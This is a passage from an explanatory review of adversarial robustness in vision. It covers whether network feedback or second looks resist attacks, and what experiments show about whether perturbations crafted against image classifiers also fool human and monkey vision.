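### Does feedback stop an attack?

Random noise is a much easier test than an adversarial perturbation. An unrolled network is an ordinary deep network, so an attacker with full knowledge of it can compute the gradient through every step and use that gradient to craft a perturbation.

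The clearest recent test of whether feedback protects against attacks comes from motion detection. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that had to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. One was RAFT, which estimates motion between video frames and refines its estimate over a chosen number of steps. The attacks changed the object's texture to hide the coming collision.

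More steps helped against white-box attacks. Under one such attack, RAFT was substantially more accurate with 12 steps than with 6, although 6 steps were no better than 1. But the extra steps didn't help against textures computed on other networks or against an attacker who could only observe RAFT's outputs. With 12 steps, RAFT was also more sensitive to fog and shaky motion. In versions of RAFT trained on coarser images, the number of steps made little consistent difference.

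If the extra steps had made RAFT more stable, it should have resisted the other attacks better too. They may instead have made its gradients harder for the attacker to follow. A defence called AARD seemed to protect detectors until Li and colleagues attacked it with smaller steps. RAFT also measures motion rather than recognising objects, so these results only hint at what feedback would do for a detector.

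### Looking again with new pixels

Feedback can only rework the signals an image has already produced, whereas an eye movement brings in new ones by pointing the sharp centre of a person's vision at another part of the scene. Unrolling can't reproduce this kind of second look, because extra layers can't restore detail that never reached the network.

Most detectors can't do anything similar. If a detector shrinks a photograph from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide, a sign that was 40 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide. Some VLMs can cut the sign out of the original photograph, enlarge it and process it as a new image. This is more like a person looking again than a loop between layers is, because the VLM can then reason about what it has found.

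There is little measured evidence that taking a second look reduces recognition errors. In the leg-counting test by Vo and colleagues, o4-mini could crop and enlarge the pictures, but this barely improved its results. Missing detail was probably not the main problem, because the extra leg was in plain view.

Enlarging should help more when the object is small. CATNet gained from an enlarged view of the object, though the researchers had marked the object's location in advance. A model working alone has to detect that its first answer may be wrong and then select the region to enlarge. o4-mini dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at both.

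## Can people be fooled in the same way?

Changing a photograph by a few brightness levels can make a detector miss everything in it, while people see nothing wrong. This suggests that human vision doesn't share the weakness, but it isn't a fair test, because attackers compute such changes against a network and nobody can compute them against a person. Several experiments have tried to get around this problem. Most found that perturbations made for networks affect people slightly, and one found a very large effect.

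### What would count as fooling a person

People make visual mistakes too, as optical illusions show. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue that these mistakes are not comparable to those an attack causes in a network. An attack can start from almost any photograph and produce almost any label. In their example, changing the pixel values in a photograph of bananas by at most 1 percent of the brightness range (about 2.5 levels out of 255) made a ResNet-50 label it a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile.

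The crocodile conjecture is that no change this small to an image of a banana could make a person see a crocodile. To refute it, someone would have to show people the altered images in the centre of their view for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, ask them to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and find that they choose "crocodile".

Illusions don't meet this standard because they depend on specially constructed pictures. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, works because of how its lines are arranged, and a tiny change won't make a photograph of bananas flip in the same way. Blurry or ambiguous photographs don't count either, since people struggle with them before anyone alters them.

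In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) adds that illusions take skill and effort to make, while one step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. This argument is weaker than it looks because artists have no gradient for the human visual system. If they did, illusions might be easy to make.

The change can be visible. If it had to be invisible, nobody could ever be fooled, because a person who gives a different answer must have seen something different.

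### Cats and dogs in 70 milliseconds

Perturbations that fool one network often fool others. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, hoping that these would also fool people. They also gave each network an input filter that blurred the image towards its edges, as the eye does.

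Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation changed each pixel value by up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit in attacks on detectors. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

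People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference in error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points for what appears to be the same experiment. Networks that were not used to make the perturbations were fooled by them 57 to 89 percent of the time.

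A perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding useful details. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both available answers were wrong. For example, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They picked "dog" more often than chance, so the perturbation pushed them towards a particular answer.

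The conditions made mistakes likely, however. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that people were right only about 75 percent of the time even on unaltered pictures, and that the two possible answers were always similar things. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would mistake one thing for something very different, such as a banana for a crocodile.

Elsayed and colleagues report that the pictures generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time, and suggest that recurrence and feedback may protect them. They also suggest that unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that researchers can't find using one-pass networks. The protective effect of time became less certain when Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. People got 13.5 percent of the altered pictures wrong, compared with 8.9 percent of the controls.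 Extra time reduced errors but left a gap of almost 5 points, some of which may come from perturbations covering the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

### Guessing what the machine said

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) instead asked whether people can tell what a network will mistake a picture for. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel".

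One test used 3D computer models of 106 objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network labels a power drill from several angles. People saw three views of an object and chose between the network's label and a random one. For 78 percent of the objects, they chose the network's label more often than chance.

That percentage doesn't show how strong the agreement was. An object counts the same whether 52 of 100 people choose the network's label or all 100 do. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) therefore calculated the average agreement from the same data. The last two columns show it alongside the level expected from guessing.

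| Test | People above chance (%) | Images above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98 | 94 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91 | 71 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88 | 79 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81 | 100 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | 89 | 73 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
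| Photographs with a small patch | 87 | 100 | 73.5 | 50 |
| Three-dimensional objects | 83 | 78 | 59.6 | 50 |

In the test with 48 labels, 88 percent of people did better than chance, but they matched the network on only about 5 of 48 pictures on average. Even blindfolded people would have produced a fairly high figure. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches, plus half of those with exactly one. By luck alone, about 26.4 percent of people would get two or more matches and 37.2 percent would get exactly one:

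26.4 + 37.2 / 2 = 45 percent

People did share some of the network's answers, but much less often than the headline figures suggest. Agreement also depended heavily on the image. Dujmović and colleagues compared patterns that a network labelled as the same object with equal confidence. People often agreed with the network on the patterns that looked most like the object, but agreed less often than chance on those that looked least like it. On a new set of television-static images made to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18, people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.

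Guessing a label is also different from being fooled. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A classifier's output can't show that difference, because the classifier has to give its best label either way.

### A slight push with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much fainter perturbations affect people who can look for as long as they like. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version showed a cat. The researchers had altered one to make networks lean towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The changes were between 2 and 16 brightness levels, which includes the range that researchers use against detectors.

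People chose the version the networks favoured about 6 percentage points more often than chance across the four sizes tested. Their choices also shifted when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", so they weren't simply picking the sharper or less distorted picture. The experiment included 389 people, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

This effect is still far from making someone see a cat. When people named single pictures, they made relatively few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. The perturbation seems to matter mainly when nothing else helps people choose between two nearly identical pictures.

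In a direct comparison, people found perturbations from a transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation contained stronger edges.

### When the perturbation comes from a robust network

The large effect came from changing the network that generated the perturbations. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose one of nine animal categories.

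With the strongest perturbations in the main test, people failed to name the original animal in about 90 percent of their answers. When the researchers tried to make people see a particular animal, such as a frog instead of a dog, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size generated with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with the same total change, didn't work either.

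Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features probably explains the difference. An attack on a robust network has to alter more substantial features that people also use, such as the shape of an ear, rather than just a fine pattern.

These changes were not tiny. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total size of a perturbation, the measure that Lébé and colleagues used for LipSSD, to 30, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image, that is:

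30 / √150,528 = 0.077

A change with a total size of 30 equals about 20 brightness levels per value, nearly eight times the limit in the crocodile conjecture, so this result doesn't disprove the conjecture. Still, random noise of the same size doesn't stop people from recognising an object. The effect on people, as on networks, depends on how the change is arranged.

These people may not have been fooled. If a perturbation gives a picture of a dog the features of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their pictures still showed the original animal, because people saw it when they had enough time. That check is harder to apply here, because the disruption was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 100. The result shows that fairly small changes to a picture can alter what people see, but not that what they see is wrong. It also suggests that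 several hundred milliseconds of extra processing don't undo the effect.

### Attacking a monkey's neurons

Behaviour shows only the final answer, so Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the ventral stream. They recorded from 21 sites, each picking up the activity of neurons near one electrode, and repeated the following steps over six days:

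1. Use a network to predict how each site responds to pictures.
2. Compute perturbations that should change the predicted response as much as possible.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each and record the real responses.
4. Retrain the network on those recordings, so that the next day's perturbations work better.

To compare neurons with units in a network, they divided the change in response by how much the response normally varies between pictures:

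sensitivity = average largest change under attack / normal variation

If a site's response normally varies by 20 spikes per second and an attack changes it by 10, its sensitivity is 0.5. Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons.

The neurons responded even to a perturbation with a total size of 1, which is less than changing a single pixel from black to white. At a size of 10, altered pictures from the category that a site normally responded to least made it fire 310 times per second on average, compared with 216 for the category it normally responded to most. The altered pictures usually didn't look like that category, though.

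Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the monkey mistook one object for another. It may not have, because recognition depends on many neurons together, and an attack that strongly affects one site may barely change their combined signal.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used similar attacks to compare computer models of the human visual system. They fitted 14 standard networks and several robust versions of ResNet-50 to brain scans of four people who looked at 1,000 pictures. The models were almost equally good at predicting activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. But perturbations too faint for people to notice drastically changed the standard models' predictions and had much less effect on the robust models'.

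Perturbations made for one standard model had little effect on the others, so the models must reach similar predictions in different ways. Perturbations made for robust models transferred better. Those meant to raise activity in the face area made pictures look more like faces when the changes were strong enough to see.

McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that the robust models are more like the brain, but they tested the altered pictures only on models, not on people in a scanner. They assume that a change people can't see has little effect on the brain's response. The monkey recordings give some reason to doubt that, although a brain scan averages over far more neurons than an electrode does.

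### What makes a comparison fair

People and networks are rarely tested under the same conditions. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) recommends matching the conditions as closely as possible and stating any remaining differences. In one of its case studies, a reported difference in how people and networks recognise objects disappeared under matched conditions.

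Viewing time is hard to match because a standard network computes the same answer however long the picture is shown, while a person given more time can process it further or move their eyes. Researchers therefore need short exposures to compare people with a one-pass network and longer ones to compare everyday performance. People and networks should also have the same answer options, since choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000.

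Performance on even a well-matched test may not reflect the underlying competence of a person or network. Chaz Firestone, who co-wrote the label-guessing study, made this point in 2020, according to the summary in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. For example, some famous perturbations are smaller than one brightness level, so a monitor can't display them. A person who isn't fooled by such a picture hasn't passed a test of object recognition, because the change never reached their eyes.

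High scores can also mislead. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for people. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the width of the lines. A BagNet, which can only use small patches of an image, scored nearly 90 percent on the original task by detecting the loose ends of short lines, so the task didn't require following an outline all the way round.

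### Two comparisons under these rules

The claim that people and networks interpret strange patterns alike is weaker when the answer options are harder. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the patterns that Zhou and Firestone had used and asked them to choose from four labels for each. When the alternatives to the network's label were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time. Other alternatives also fitted the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for a pattern with a bright orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano". With these, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

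The network had been more than 99 percent confident when choosing from all 1,000 labels, including those three. The researchers picked the alternatives by eye to tempt people, so 28.5 percent is not a neutral estimate of agreement. But the result still suggests that people were mostly ruling out labels that didn't fit the colours or simple shapes, which is not how the network became nearly certain.

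There is good evidence that people resist ordinary networks' perturbations better than networks do. In the side-by-side test, with changes of only 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture 52 percent of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 percent of the time from the same two options. Unlimited viewing time can't explain much of this gap, because people who saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds made only slightly more mistakes, even with changes 16 times as large.

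That test is still unfair in one way. The network is much more like the networks that produced the perturbations than a brain is, so the attack suited it better. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment reduces this problem by using perturbations that work on people. People needed perturbations about twice as strong to be disrupted as often as a robust network that had not been used to make them. This advantage is far smaller than the one people have over an ordinary network.

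Nobody knows how people would do against the worst possible perturbation. Finding it would require the gradient of a person's visual system, which researchers can only approximate with a model. The results so far depend heavily on how good the model is. People ignored perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50, but those made with a robust ResNet-50 changed 90 percent of their answers. In the monkey, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the model of its neurons improved.
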